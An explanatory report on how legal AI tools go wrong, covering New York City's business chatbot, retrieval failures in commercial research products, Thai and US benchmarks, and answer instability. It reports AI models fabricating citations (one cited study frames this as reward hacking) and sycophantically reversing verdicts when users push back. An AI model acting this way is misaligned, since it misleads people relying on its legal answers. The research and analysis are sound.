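In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners, built on Microsoft's AI services and meant to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. Colin Lecher tested it for the news outlet The Markup and published the results in March 2024 in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law*. The chatbot said that landlords did not have to accept tenants with housing vouchers, that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash. New York law forbids all three practices, with a narrow exception for some small landlords. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned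 to shut it down.

None of the three rules was new; the most recent, the ban on cashless shops, dates from 2020. The wrong answers came to light because a journalist asked questions whose answers he could check. There is no record of how many business owners had asked the same questions and acted on what they read.

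## Does looking the law up solve the problem?

In most tests, retrieval helps a good deal with both outdated and invented rules, but it doesn't always prevent errors. New York City built its chatbot to draw on the city's own web pages, and the chatbot still told businesses to break the law. How much retrieval helps depends on which documents the system draws on and how the model uses them.

### From the question to the answer

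Suppose the German tenant asks a legal research tool in February 2025 whether his emailed objection counts. A typical tool goes through seven steps, and an error can enter at each. Most of the examples below come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI products by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the companies that have long dominated American legal research.

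The tool searches a collection of documents that its provider assembled beforehand. If the provider copied the German Civil Code in 2024 and never updated the copy, the tool will find the old version of section 574b and cite it accurately. A collection can also be too narrow. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, searched only articles by the company's lawyers, not cases or statutes. It gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions.

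When the question arrives, software turns it into a search query. The tenant writes about an email, but the statute uses the term "text form", so a plain word search could miss the section. Working out which area of law a question belongs to can be even harder. One question was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved articles on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on the law of negligence. Some systems also let the model decide whether to search. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* reports that OpenAI's o3, working without a search, applied *Chevron* in a law school exam because its training data ended in May 2024, a month before *Loper Bright*.

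A filter should then remove versions from the wrong date and documents from the wrong place. Without one, the Austrian civil code may look as relevant to the tenant as the German one, because both discuss leases in the same language. Documents about the wrong statute can also get through. When the researchers asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, it cited a case about tax court deadlines.

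Next, software ranks the remaining documents by how closely they match the query and passes on only the best matches. Similar wording is a poor guide to legal relevance. When Lexis+ AI was asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term.

Even when the search finds the right document, the model can misread it. Ask Practical Law AI answered that courts judge abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court abandoned in *Dobbs*. All three articles it cited discuss the overruling, and one has "Overturning of Roe" in its title. Lexis+ AI stated that sleeping on state land without permission is a crime in Missouri, citing the decision in which the state's supreme court struck that law down.

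The model can add claims to its answer that none of its sources support. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, Thomson Reuters's other product, described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Magesh and colleagues traced the claim to a 1996 court decision among the search results. They also point out that a general rule may appear far more often in a model's training data than the exception in its sources, and the model may apply the general rule instead.

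A final check can confirm that the cited sources exist and are still valid, but it won't catch a valid source that describes invalid law. Lexis+ AI supported the undue burden test with a real decision that no court had overturned, but that decision was describing *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which *Dobbs* had overruled. A check can even hide an error. The Westlaw tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out cases with a red flag. Readers then have nothing to look up for the claims most likely to be false.

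Small error rates add up over seven steps. If each step went right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and any error made the answer wrong, only about 70% of the answers would be right. Real systems can do better than this, because some errors are harmless and a model can search again after a poor result.

### Commercial research tools in 2024

Providers were marketing retrieval as a solution to hallucinations. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that it "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested such claims with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly on 22 March 2024, before running any of them, so that nobody could accuse them of picking questions that made the products fail.

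Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams. Seventy concerned particular jurisdictions or changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of these 22 asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on someone's solar panels. The researchers pasted each question into the products by hand and read the answers themselves. Another reviewer independently graded a sample of 48, and the two sets of grades agreed well (kappa 0.77).

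Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations in a narrower sense, which they take to mean only that the links led to real documents. They classed refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
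|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 65% | 42% | 19% |
| Incomplete answers | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated answers | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| *Causes, as a share of hallucinated answers* | | | |
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI only because it rarely gave a full answer. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers contained hallucinations, compared with nearly half for both Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include a false statement.

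The percentages add up to more than 100% because one answer can have several causes. The causes are also partly inferred, since the researchers could see which documents each product had found but not which passages it had passed to the model. Still, the pattern suggests the products needed different fixes. Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most, while the Westlaw tool often had good documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

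Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool often corrected false premises in questions. When one question relied on an outdated reading of a deadline in the False Claims Act, which Congress had since amended, Lexis+ AI explained the mistake and cited the updated section.

GPT-4, answering from memory, hallucinated on 43% of the same questions, according to LLRX. Retrieval probably helped, but the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it refuse less and make more errors. They also chose hard questions on purpose and warn that 17% and 33% are not estimates of how often the tools fail in ordinary use.

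### Tests since then

These were the spring 2024 versions, and both companies have had more than two years to improve them. There seems to be no independent published test of the current versions. Thomson Reuters does its own testing. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), by a vice president of the company, describes how experienced attorneys reviewed its product CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks. A vendor can learn a lot from testing its own product, but when it chooses the tasks and the standard, the results can't settle how the product compares with others.

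In July 2025, the testing company Vals AI ran an independent comparison of three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 questions about US law (*VLAIR*, 2025). LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, and vLex withdrew before publication, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

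LLRX reports that the legal products were 78% to 81% accurate and ChatGPT was 80% accurate. The lawyers scored 69% according to LLRX and 71% according to an Alexi press release on Business Wire. All four systems looked things up, and ChatGPT, which searched the web, did about as well as the products that searched the legal companies' own collections, though Alexi's press release claims that its product was 8% more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary law. Accuracy fell by 14 points on questions that required a survey of many states' laws, which takes dozens of successful searches.

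LLRX also describes a randomized trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, in which 127 law students did legal tasks. Students who used Vincent AI, vLex's retrieval tool, made about as many hallucination errors as students without AI. Students who used o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model with no retrieval, wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations. The trial tested people working with a tool, and some students may have caught the tool's errors.

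*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) is a harder test, with 413 open-ended, expert-written questions on US law. Thirteen models answered them using tools to search the web and case law and to read what they found. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, was fully correct on 42.9% of the questions. Scores were lower where a model had to reconcile conflicting authorities.

The benchmark's scores do not show that legal AI got worse between 2025 and 2026. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that also uses the benchmark, explains that an answer counts only if it meets every item on the expert's list, because a partly correct legal answer can sound right and still omit a critical point. If the list has six items and a model meets each one 87% of the time, independently, it will meet all six only 43% of the time. The same system could score in the eighties on a test that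 gives partial credit.

The strict score is often more relevant for judging whether an act is lawful, because a single missed exception can reverse the answer, though some items on a list will matter less. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.8, so 42.9% is probably no longer the best score a model can reach.

### Half of the decisions cite law that has changed

None of these tests distinguishes a system that found the wrong version of a law from one that reasoned badly about the right version. Akarajaradwong and colleagues made this distinction for Thailand. To measure how much of the law in past decisions is out of date, they first compared the text of each section cited in 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts on the day of the decision with its text on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, the legislature had amended or repealed at least one cited section by that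 date.

The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions go back to 1935, and 23.3% for a specialized appeal court whose decisions begin in 2016. For the Constitutional Court it was 62.4%, because Thailand replaced its constitution in 2007 and again in 2017. For the administrative courts the share was 42.6%, and one in six of their judgments cites an act that no longer exists.

A decision counts toward these figures if even one of its citations has changed, however slightly, so they don't mean that half of all legal answers would be wrong. But they do show the risk in a collection that mixes court decisions with statutes, as most legal collections do. A decision from 2012 may clearly state the rule of its day, and a model that finds it may repeat that rule without checking the current statute.

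Most legal benchmarks could not detect such an error. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 of them from 19 jurisdictions and found that only nine fully record which version of a statute the right answer relies on.

### What the wrong version costs

One benchmark contains 1,670 court cases with known dates. In one of them, an insured woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused in 2014 because the relevant section of the law did not list siblings. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that reads today's text will award the money.

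Each model had to give a verdict, reasons and the sections that applied. Three other models graded each answer from 0 to 10 under the Thai bar examiners' rules, which cap an answer with the wrong verdict at 4. The final grade was the median of the three.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave thirteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) the exact sections the court had relied on. To isolate the effect of the law's version, they had each model answer once with the text in force on the day of the decision and once with the current text, though repealed sections had no current text.

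| Cited law since the decision | Points lost with current text | Court's verdict reached, current text | Court's verdict reached, text in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.01 | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| Amended | 0.25 | 57.6% | 59.2% |
| Repealed | 0.79 | 53.9% | 58.4% |

The wrong version of the law rarely changed the verdict, but it weakened the reasoning. Among answers that matched the court's verdict, the average grade fell from 5.12 to 4.83 where the law had been amended and from 4.83 to 3.88 where it had been repealed.

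This is only limited reassurance for someone who just wants to know whether an act was lawful. Even with the right text, the models reached the court's verdict only about 60% of the time, so their verdicts did not depend closely on what the text said. A model that reads the law better can lose more when the text is wrong. Muse Glimmer, the strongest of the thirteen models, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law. The changes in verdict are also net figures, so some verdicts may have gone from wrong to right while others went from right to wrong.

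Many amendments also make no difference to the case. In 331 of the 759 cases with amended law, only the wording had changed. Thailand's rule on dividing property after divorce, for example, changed from "the man and the woman" to "each spouse". Using the current text did not lower scores in those cases, but it lowered them by 0.45 points in the other 428, where the amendment had changed the rule that decided the question. If all the lost correct verdicts were in those 428 cases, the loss there would be about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 across all 759.

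In the German test every question turns on the version, so it shows what happens when the version matters, while the Thai cases give a better idea of how often it matters in real disputes. (They are not a random sample either, since the researchers preferred difficult cases and balanced them by decade and by whether the law had changed.)

A short amendment can matter more than a long one. One section of the Thai Bankruptcy Act protects people who acquire property in good faith. It used to apply to the two sections before it, but since 1999 it has named only one of them. That small edit removed the protection in a case from 1996. On average, small edits that changed a rule lowered scores by 0.21 points, compared with about 0.05 for large edits that changed only the wording.

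Next, the models had to find the sections themselves with a search tool. Searching the statutes in force on the date of the decision instead of current statutes raised scores by 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law. These gains were smaller than when the models were given the right text, because the search often failed to find it. The search found the sections the court used 48% of the time with the dated collection and 40% with the current one, which contains no repealed law.

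Nobody has run this comparison on the strongest commercial models. They might lose more, as the better open-weight models did, or they might have learned the older text well enough to detect that something is wrong.

### Models that search and models that don't

A second experiment does include those stronger models. It uses 500 cases that Akarajaradwong and colleagues keep secret so that nobody can train on them. Thirty-three models answered under three conditions: from memory, with a tool for searching the law in force, and with the sections of law the court applied. The table shows some of the scores out of 10, as of 13 November 2026.

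| Model | From memory | With search | With the court's sections | Searches per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 | 8.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.56 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 | 17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.49 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 7.4 |
| Pathumma 8B Think | 1.71 | 1.46 | 2.70 | 2.8 |
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal | 1.18 | 0.87 | 1.92 | 0.0 |

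The best models hardly need search to avoid inventing statutes. From memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Claude Opus 5.5 invented 0.2%. Weaker models invented far more, with GLM 5.3 Flash at 14.9% and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, the worst, at 53.0%. Most of the 19,815 inventions named a law that does not exist. Only 3,606 cited a missing section of a real law, consistent with the earlier point that a guessed section number often happens to be real.

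With search, 27 of the 33 models scored higher, by between 0.21 and 2.60 points. Models that scored lower without search generally gained more, provided they used the tool. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, and it did as well with search as when it was given the court's sections. Claude Fable 5.1 gained only 0.38 points, but its score from memory was already higher than any open-weight model's score with search.

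Six models did slightly worse with the tool, by 0.08 to 0.31 points. Four of them never used it, Typhoon-S searched in about one case in three, and Pathumma searched 2.8 times per case but could not make use of what it found. Adding a search tool to a model therefore does not ensure that any of its answers come from current law.

Training a model on legal texts does not reliably fix this, and it can make things worse. OpenThai 2.0 Legal's developers started with a model that searched 2.9 times per case and trained it further on Thai legal material. The resulting model never searched, and with the tool available it scored 0.58 points lower than the original. Z.ai had more success with GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, which searched more often than the model it came from and scored 0.63 points higher with the tool. It knew slightly less law from memory than the original model, so its legal training seems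 to have taught it to search for and apply the law rather than to remember it.

Even with perfect retrieval, models still have trouble applying the law. When given the sections the court used, the commercial models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of answers and the open-weight models in 39% to 79%. Some of the cases were probably open questions on which a good lawyer could also have disagreed with the court.

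There are reasons to be cautious about the ranking. Most models answered each question only once. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI graded the answers. Those companies' models also fill the top seven places, and earlier research has found that models favor their own answers. Anthropic's models also selected the cases and extracted the questions, though human reviewers checked every item. Because the courts publish their decisions, a model may remember some of the cases from its training, which would raise its score when it answers from memory.

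### Checking whether a document is still current

A search can also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites Ahmed and colleagues (2026), who found that outdated documents in the search results led a model to give wrong answers to questions it had previously got right. Larger models did better if the text stated explicitly when the old information stopped applying. The paper also cites Molfetta and colleagues (2026), who found that models rely too heavily on false legal sources that look authoritative, and that larger models appear more susceptible.

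One safeguard is to have a second model check the citations in each answer against an amendment record, a list of which document replaced which and when. These records are rarely complete, and *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* reports an experiment on what happens when the record has a gap.

The experiment used internet standards instead of laws because their publisher keeps an exact record of replacements. The researchers took 48 standards that had been replaced by newer ones and wrote answers that wrongly cited the old ones. The reviewing model saw both documents' titles, dates and summaries, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement. With a complete record, each of the four models caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, but a simple lookup in the record would have done the same.

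The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those errors each model caught.

| Reviewing model | Documents only, no record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
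| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four models did better with no record than with an incomplete one. With an incomplete record, they mostly approved the outdated citation without comment, although they had the evidence against it. Changing the record's wording from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" hardly helped. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches for three models, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 8 of 48 citations of standards that were still valid, compared with none when it relied on the record.

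A citator is also a kind of amendment record, and even the best ones have gaps. If models treat citators as they treated this record, adding a reviewing model will do little about those gaps. But this was one experiment on one kind of document, with 36 distinct gaps, so it is only suggestive for law. Changes in law may well be harder to spot. A new internet standard usually repeats much of the old one's title and summary, which makes the replacement easy to notice. Each new standard in the experiment also replaced a whole document, whereas legislatures often change a single phrase.

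A reviewing model also has to pay attention to the date a question concerns. In a pilot, the small model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but it also objected to 43 of 48 citations that were correct on the date in question, because it was rejecting old documents. A reviewer like that would reject the right statute for the German blood sample of 2017.

### Building the dated collection

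This all assumes that someone has assembled the dated versions. A developer can have a language model assemble them from the amending acts, but models often get the text wrong. The share of exact texts fell from 50% for one amendment to 21% for a chain. That is roughly what one would expect if each amendment had an independent 50% chance of being right, since two in a row would succeed 25% of the time and three 12.5%. Errors may also build on each other, because each new amendment edits a text that may already be wrong.

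A mistake of this kind does more damage than a mistake in a single answer, because every later question about that section retrieves the same faulty text, and the citation check will confirm that the answer matches it. Records of amendments can contain such mistakes too. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* includes a case study of Indian rules on rooftop solar panels, in which the amendment record extracted by an AI system had both wrong and missing links.

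Developers can avoid the risk where the state publishes past versions of its laws, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues say the UK, Australia and Canada do. Elsewhere, compiling those versions can be a large job. Their collection for Thailand alone contains 394,943 dated texts of 106,041 statute sections.

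## How do these errors make settled law look open, or open law look settled?

A useful answer about lawfulness includes how certain it is. A shop owner who hears that a practice is clearly legal will go ahead, while one who hears that courts disagree may call a lawyer first. Missing, outdated and invented authorities can make an answer seem more or less certain than it should, and can also make it wrong.

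### Four ways to misjudge the state of the law

Take the hypothetical state whose highest court held in 1980 that a dog owner pays for a bite only if he knew the dog was dangerous, and overruled that decision in 2015. The owner of a dog that has never bitten anyone before asks whether he has to pay. An AI working only from the 1980 decision will answer that he clearly owes nothing, when the law is now settled that he has to pay.

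A settled question can also look open because the AI has never seen the statute or ruling that settled it. Suppose two US appeals courts disagree over whether a federal wage law covers the time workers spend waiting for a security check, and Congress then amends the law to cover it. An AI whose training ended before the amendment will report that the courts still disagree, and an employer may decide that not paying for that time is a reasonable risk.

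An invented holding does the reverse by making an open question look settled. Whether the German tenant with the emailed objection may stay in his flat is probably an open question. If a chatbot invents a ruling by Germany's highest civil court that two months of fruitless searching is always enough to let a tenant stay, he will think his right to stay is settled.

An invented or outdated conflict between court decisions can make settled law look open. Suppose every court that has considered the point has held that a landlord may not enter a flat without notice. If a chatbot cites an invented decision allowing entry, a landlord may wrongly conclude that the law is unclear.

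Outdated conflicts are harder to spot because the decisions are real. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026), which proposes a legal AI system for India, describes three ways in which Indian precedents conflict. Two benches of the same size may reach opposite conclusions about one provision, a court may rely on a precedent without noticing that another court has overruled it, or a court may distinguish an earlier case so broadly that it effectively contradicts it. When the system finds an unresolved conflict, it reports it with low confidence and does not pick a side. That is the right response when two equal benches disagree. But a court that mistakenly relied on an overruled precedent has not reopened the question, and a low-confidence answer there could make settled law look open. The system labels the type of conflict, so a reader who understands the label could tell the difference.

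Outdated law can also make an open question look settled. The agency's rule on neighboring plants was clearly lawful under *Chevron*, but after *Loper Bright* good lawyers could disagree about whether it is.

An AI can make an open question look settled without getting any authority wrong. In *Snell*, a US insurance dispute, one issue was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", and Judge Kevin Newsom put the question to a language model. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) reports that the model gave an unqualified yes, or the opposite answer when the prompt was different. The paper defines "ambiguity collapse" as a model settling on one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. It also cites work by Blank and Osofsky on an older example, the US tax agency's Interactive Tax Assistant, which reduces questions such as whether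 an expense is "necessary" to yes or no. A taxpayer may rely on the result and learn only later that courts disagree.

### How much is a recalled holding worth?

Suppose an AI puts the chance that an act is lawful at 50% before considering any authority, then recalls a holding that supports the act. If the holding is real, suppose it is 19 times as likely to turn up when the act is lawful as when it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 1 by 19, giving 19 to 1, or 95%. The AI should be less certain than this if it may have invented the holding.

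Now suppose that 25% of such holdings are invented, roughly the rate of invented citations that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5, and that an invented holding is equally likely whether or not the act is lawful. An invented holding is then no evidence at all and leaves the chance at 50%. The AI cannot tell which kind it has recalled, so the chance that the act is lawful is the weighted average:

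0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 50% = 83.75%

At the 1.23% rate of the best GPT-4o models, the same calculation gives 94.4%.

The result is worse if the user asks for a case on their own side and the 25% invention rate applies only to acts that are in fact lawful. Suppose the AI produces 100 supporting cases for 100 lawful acts, 75 real and 25 invented. For 100 unlawful acts, it finds a real supporting case only about 4 times (75 divided by 19) but still invents 25. Of these 129 supporting cases, 100 concern lawful acts, so the chance that the act is lawful is about 78%. The share of invented cases across both groups rises to 39%. With an invention rate of 1.23% instead of 25%, the chance that the act is lawful is still 94%.

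The starting point of 50% and the factor of 19 are made up, and the calculation also assumes the AI describes every real holding correctly. The weakest assumption is probably that invented holdings are neutral. If every invented holding concerned an unlawful act, the 83.75% would fall to 71%. If every one concerned a lawful act, it would rise to 96%.

An invented case can support either the correct rule or a mistaken one. A model that knows the general rule but no case for it may invent a case that states the rule correctly. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that when people without lawyers ask a model for help, the most likely bad outcome is that the model accepts their mistaken legal premises and builds on them. Someone who wrongly believes that his act is lawful will ask for cases that mostly don't exist, and the model may make them up. The paper offers this as a plausible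 argument and does not measure it.

How often models invent citations also depends on the prompt. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports a fabrication rate of 17.87% for legal questions under a neutral prompt. The rate rose sharply when the prompt indicated that citations were expected, partly because the models then cited more.

Citations that do not support their claims can be far more common than invented ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), another model graded 5,140 citations of legal provisions by 15 models. Only 1.6% of the provisions did not exist, but 45.2% were real provisions that did not support the claim. If all of these are worthless as evidence, the chance in the example falls from 95% to about 74%. The chance would be about 91% for GPT-5.4, which got 90.3% of its citations right, and about 60% for Nemotron 49B, which got 23.1%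 right. These figures are probably too low, because a model can cite the wrong article for a rule that does exist. The grades look reliable, since a three-person legal team checked a sample and agreed with them in 91% of cases.

### Several citations from one model

A lawyer who finds three independent decisions supporting the same point has good reason to be more confident than if they had found only one. This reasoning does not apply to three holdings recalled by a single model, which are not independent evidence.

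At an invention rate of 25%, one holding raises the odds that the act is lawful from 1 to about 5.2. If three holdings were independent, the odds would rise to about 137, or 99.3%. But suppose that the model either knows this area of law, in which case all three holdings are real, or doesn't, in which case it has invented all three. Three real holdings would make it almost certain that the act is lawful, so the chance is now

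0.75 × 99.99% + 0.25 × 50% ≈ 87.5%.

Even a hundred more holdings would barely raise this figure, because there would still be a 25% chance that all of them are worthless.

Real models are somewhere in between, since they can mix real and invented cases in one document. But the errors probably come together, because all the citations depend on the same training data, and a gap in it affects every one of them. A model also generates each citation based on the text it has already written, so once it has stated a wrong rule, it is more likely to produce cases that support that rule, as with the fake opinions in *Mata*.

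A second model is not a fully independent check either. Demir asked models which holding a court had cited a case for, and removed the correct holding from some of the questions. In one example, all six chat models chose the same wrong holding.

### When the rule may be out of date

So far the example has assumed that a real holding is still law. Suppose instead that the AI remembers a real rule that has a 90% chance of still being valid. If the rule is valid, the act is lawful with a probability of 95%, and if it isn't, with a probability of 30%. The overall chance is

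0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%.

Suppose a developer tells a system to call a question settled when one answer has a probability of at least 90%. If the system ignores the risk that its law is outdated, it will calculate 95% and call the question settled without a warning, although the correct probability is below 90%. The table combines this risk with the invention rates that Liu and colleagues measured.

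| Share of recalled holdings that are invented | Chance the act is lawful if the rule is certainly valid | Chance the act is lawful if the rule has a 90% chance of being valid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 88.5% |
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o models) | 94.4% | 88.0% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| 25% (GPT-3.5) | 83.8% | 78.9% |

In this example, a 10% risk that a rule is outdated does more damage than a 6.57% invention rate. An outdated rule makes the act probably unlawful, whereas an invented holding leaves the chance at 50%.

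The rule would need about a 92.3% chance of being valid for the answer to reach 90%. The rough estimate from the Thai civil code put the chance that a single provision was unchanged 18 months after the cutoff at 98.3%, which is high enough. The chance that five provisions were all unchanged was 91.6%. If a change to any one of them reduced the chance of lawfulness to 30%, an answer that depends on all five would be at 89.5%, just below the threshold.

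The threshold is still unreliable when the calculation includes staleness. A system that arrives at 88.5% will classify the question as open, yet in nine out of ten such situations the rule is still valid and the question is settled by the developer's own standard. The question is open only in the tenth, where there is a 30% chance that the act is lawful. Because a single average combines these cases, it would be more accurate to answer that the act is almost certainly lawful if the rule still stands, and that the rule may have changed.

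An AI judging the tenant's email might reasonably put the chance that the objection is valid at 50% if it doesn't know whether the text-form rule had taken effect by 20 February 2025, although the question was never open. The AI needs the date the rule took effect, and legal argument would not help.

### Models that change their answers

If an AI gives different answers to the same legal question, the law might seem open. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on how often AI answers vary in this way.

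The study used 500 decisions of the US federal appeals courts in which one judge on the panel dissented. It left out very short cases, which tend to be decided on simple procedural points, very long ones, and disputes under state law. OpenAI's o1 model summarized each case in five paragraphs, three on the facts and one on the best arguments for each side. It also changed the names, because the models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. It was instructed to present both sides with equal strength and not to hint at the result.

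The researchers then asked each of three models from 2024 which party should win, 20 times per question. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same.

| Model | Questions with changing answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
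| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

When tested on 50 of the questions, o1 changed its answer on 14 (28%), though its temperature is fixed at a higher setting.

On many of the unstable questions, GPT-4o and Gemini still gave the same answer almost every time. Twenty tries can also miss rare changes, because a model that gives the less common answer 1% of the time has only an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20 tries.

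A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. One question depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was more extensive than necessary. Models found that it was not when they upheld the restriction, and that it was when they ruled the other way.

Judges had split on all 500 questions, but Claude gave the same answer 20 times out of 20 on 447 of them. Anyone who took a steady answer as a sign of settled law would have called 89% of these questions settled from Claude's answers, 57% from GPT-4o's and about half from Gemini's. A steady answer is not necessarily a fault, since a careful judge would also decide the same open question the same way each time, but it doesn't show that other judges would agree.

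The three models were also mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on 24 of the 500 questions, compared with about 11.5 expected if their instability were unrelated. The correlations between the models' stability were weak, between 0.12 and 0.18. So some questions probably make models in general unstable, but most of the instability depends on the model.

Agreement between models is no better as a test. Pairs of models agreed on 70% to 79% of the answers, far more often than any of them agreed with the court. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have favored one side on some questions, or that the models learned from similar texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that if all systems interpret a contested term the same way, people may come to believe it only ever had one meaning.

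The study includes no questions on which all the judges agreed, so it can't show whether models waver more on open questions than on settled ones. A question that was open when the court heard the case may also be settled now. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) describes how judges apply existing case law and how their decisions then become part of the law for future cases. A 2–1 decision normally binds later panels of the same court as firmly as a unanimous one, unless a higher authority has replaced it. A system with all the current authorities would find that decision and follow it, so low agreement with the court may partly show that the models did not recognize the precedent.

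### Models that follow the better advocate

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested whether the quality of the arguments changes a model's verdict. They used 15 cases on which judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The American cases came from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection.

Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, for both sides of each case. The researchers then gave the facts, the legal issue and two opposing arguments by different advocates to 20 "judges", which were models at various reasoning settings. Each advocate argued both sides of the cases at random, so a judge who decided purely on the merits would let each advocate win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability for a pair of advocates as

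*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of wins and *n* is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75% of the time, *p* is 0.25.

All 20 judges were persuadable to a statistically significant degree. Across all pairs of advocates, the better one won 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairs, usually GPT-5.1 against the much older GPT-4o, the better one won 63% to over 90% of the time.

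In a further test, the researchers swapped the order of the two sides. In another, a model first decided a case from the facts alone and then received only an argument for the opposite result, either in a fresh prompt or as a reply to its first answer. The table gives some of the results.

| Judge | Better advocate's win rate, most unequal pair | Verdict changed when the order was swapped | Verdict changed by a one-sided argument, fresh prompt | Verdict changed by a one-sided argument, reply to its first answer |
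|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (without reasoning) | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5-nano seems to have been hardly able to tell the arguments apart, although it looks like the most independent judge in the first column. The other columns show that its verdict depended on the order of the arguments more often than not, and that it usually gave in to a single argument. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the larger commercial models resisted persuasion because they had formed a view of the case, while some small ones decided at random.

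Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict much more often when the argument came as a reply to its own answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with the user. This matters especially for open questions. A user who pushes back with his side may get an answer in his favor, and his opponent could get the opposite answer the same way. Each might then think the law is clear.

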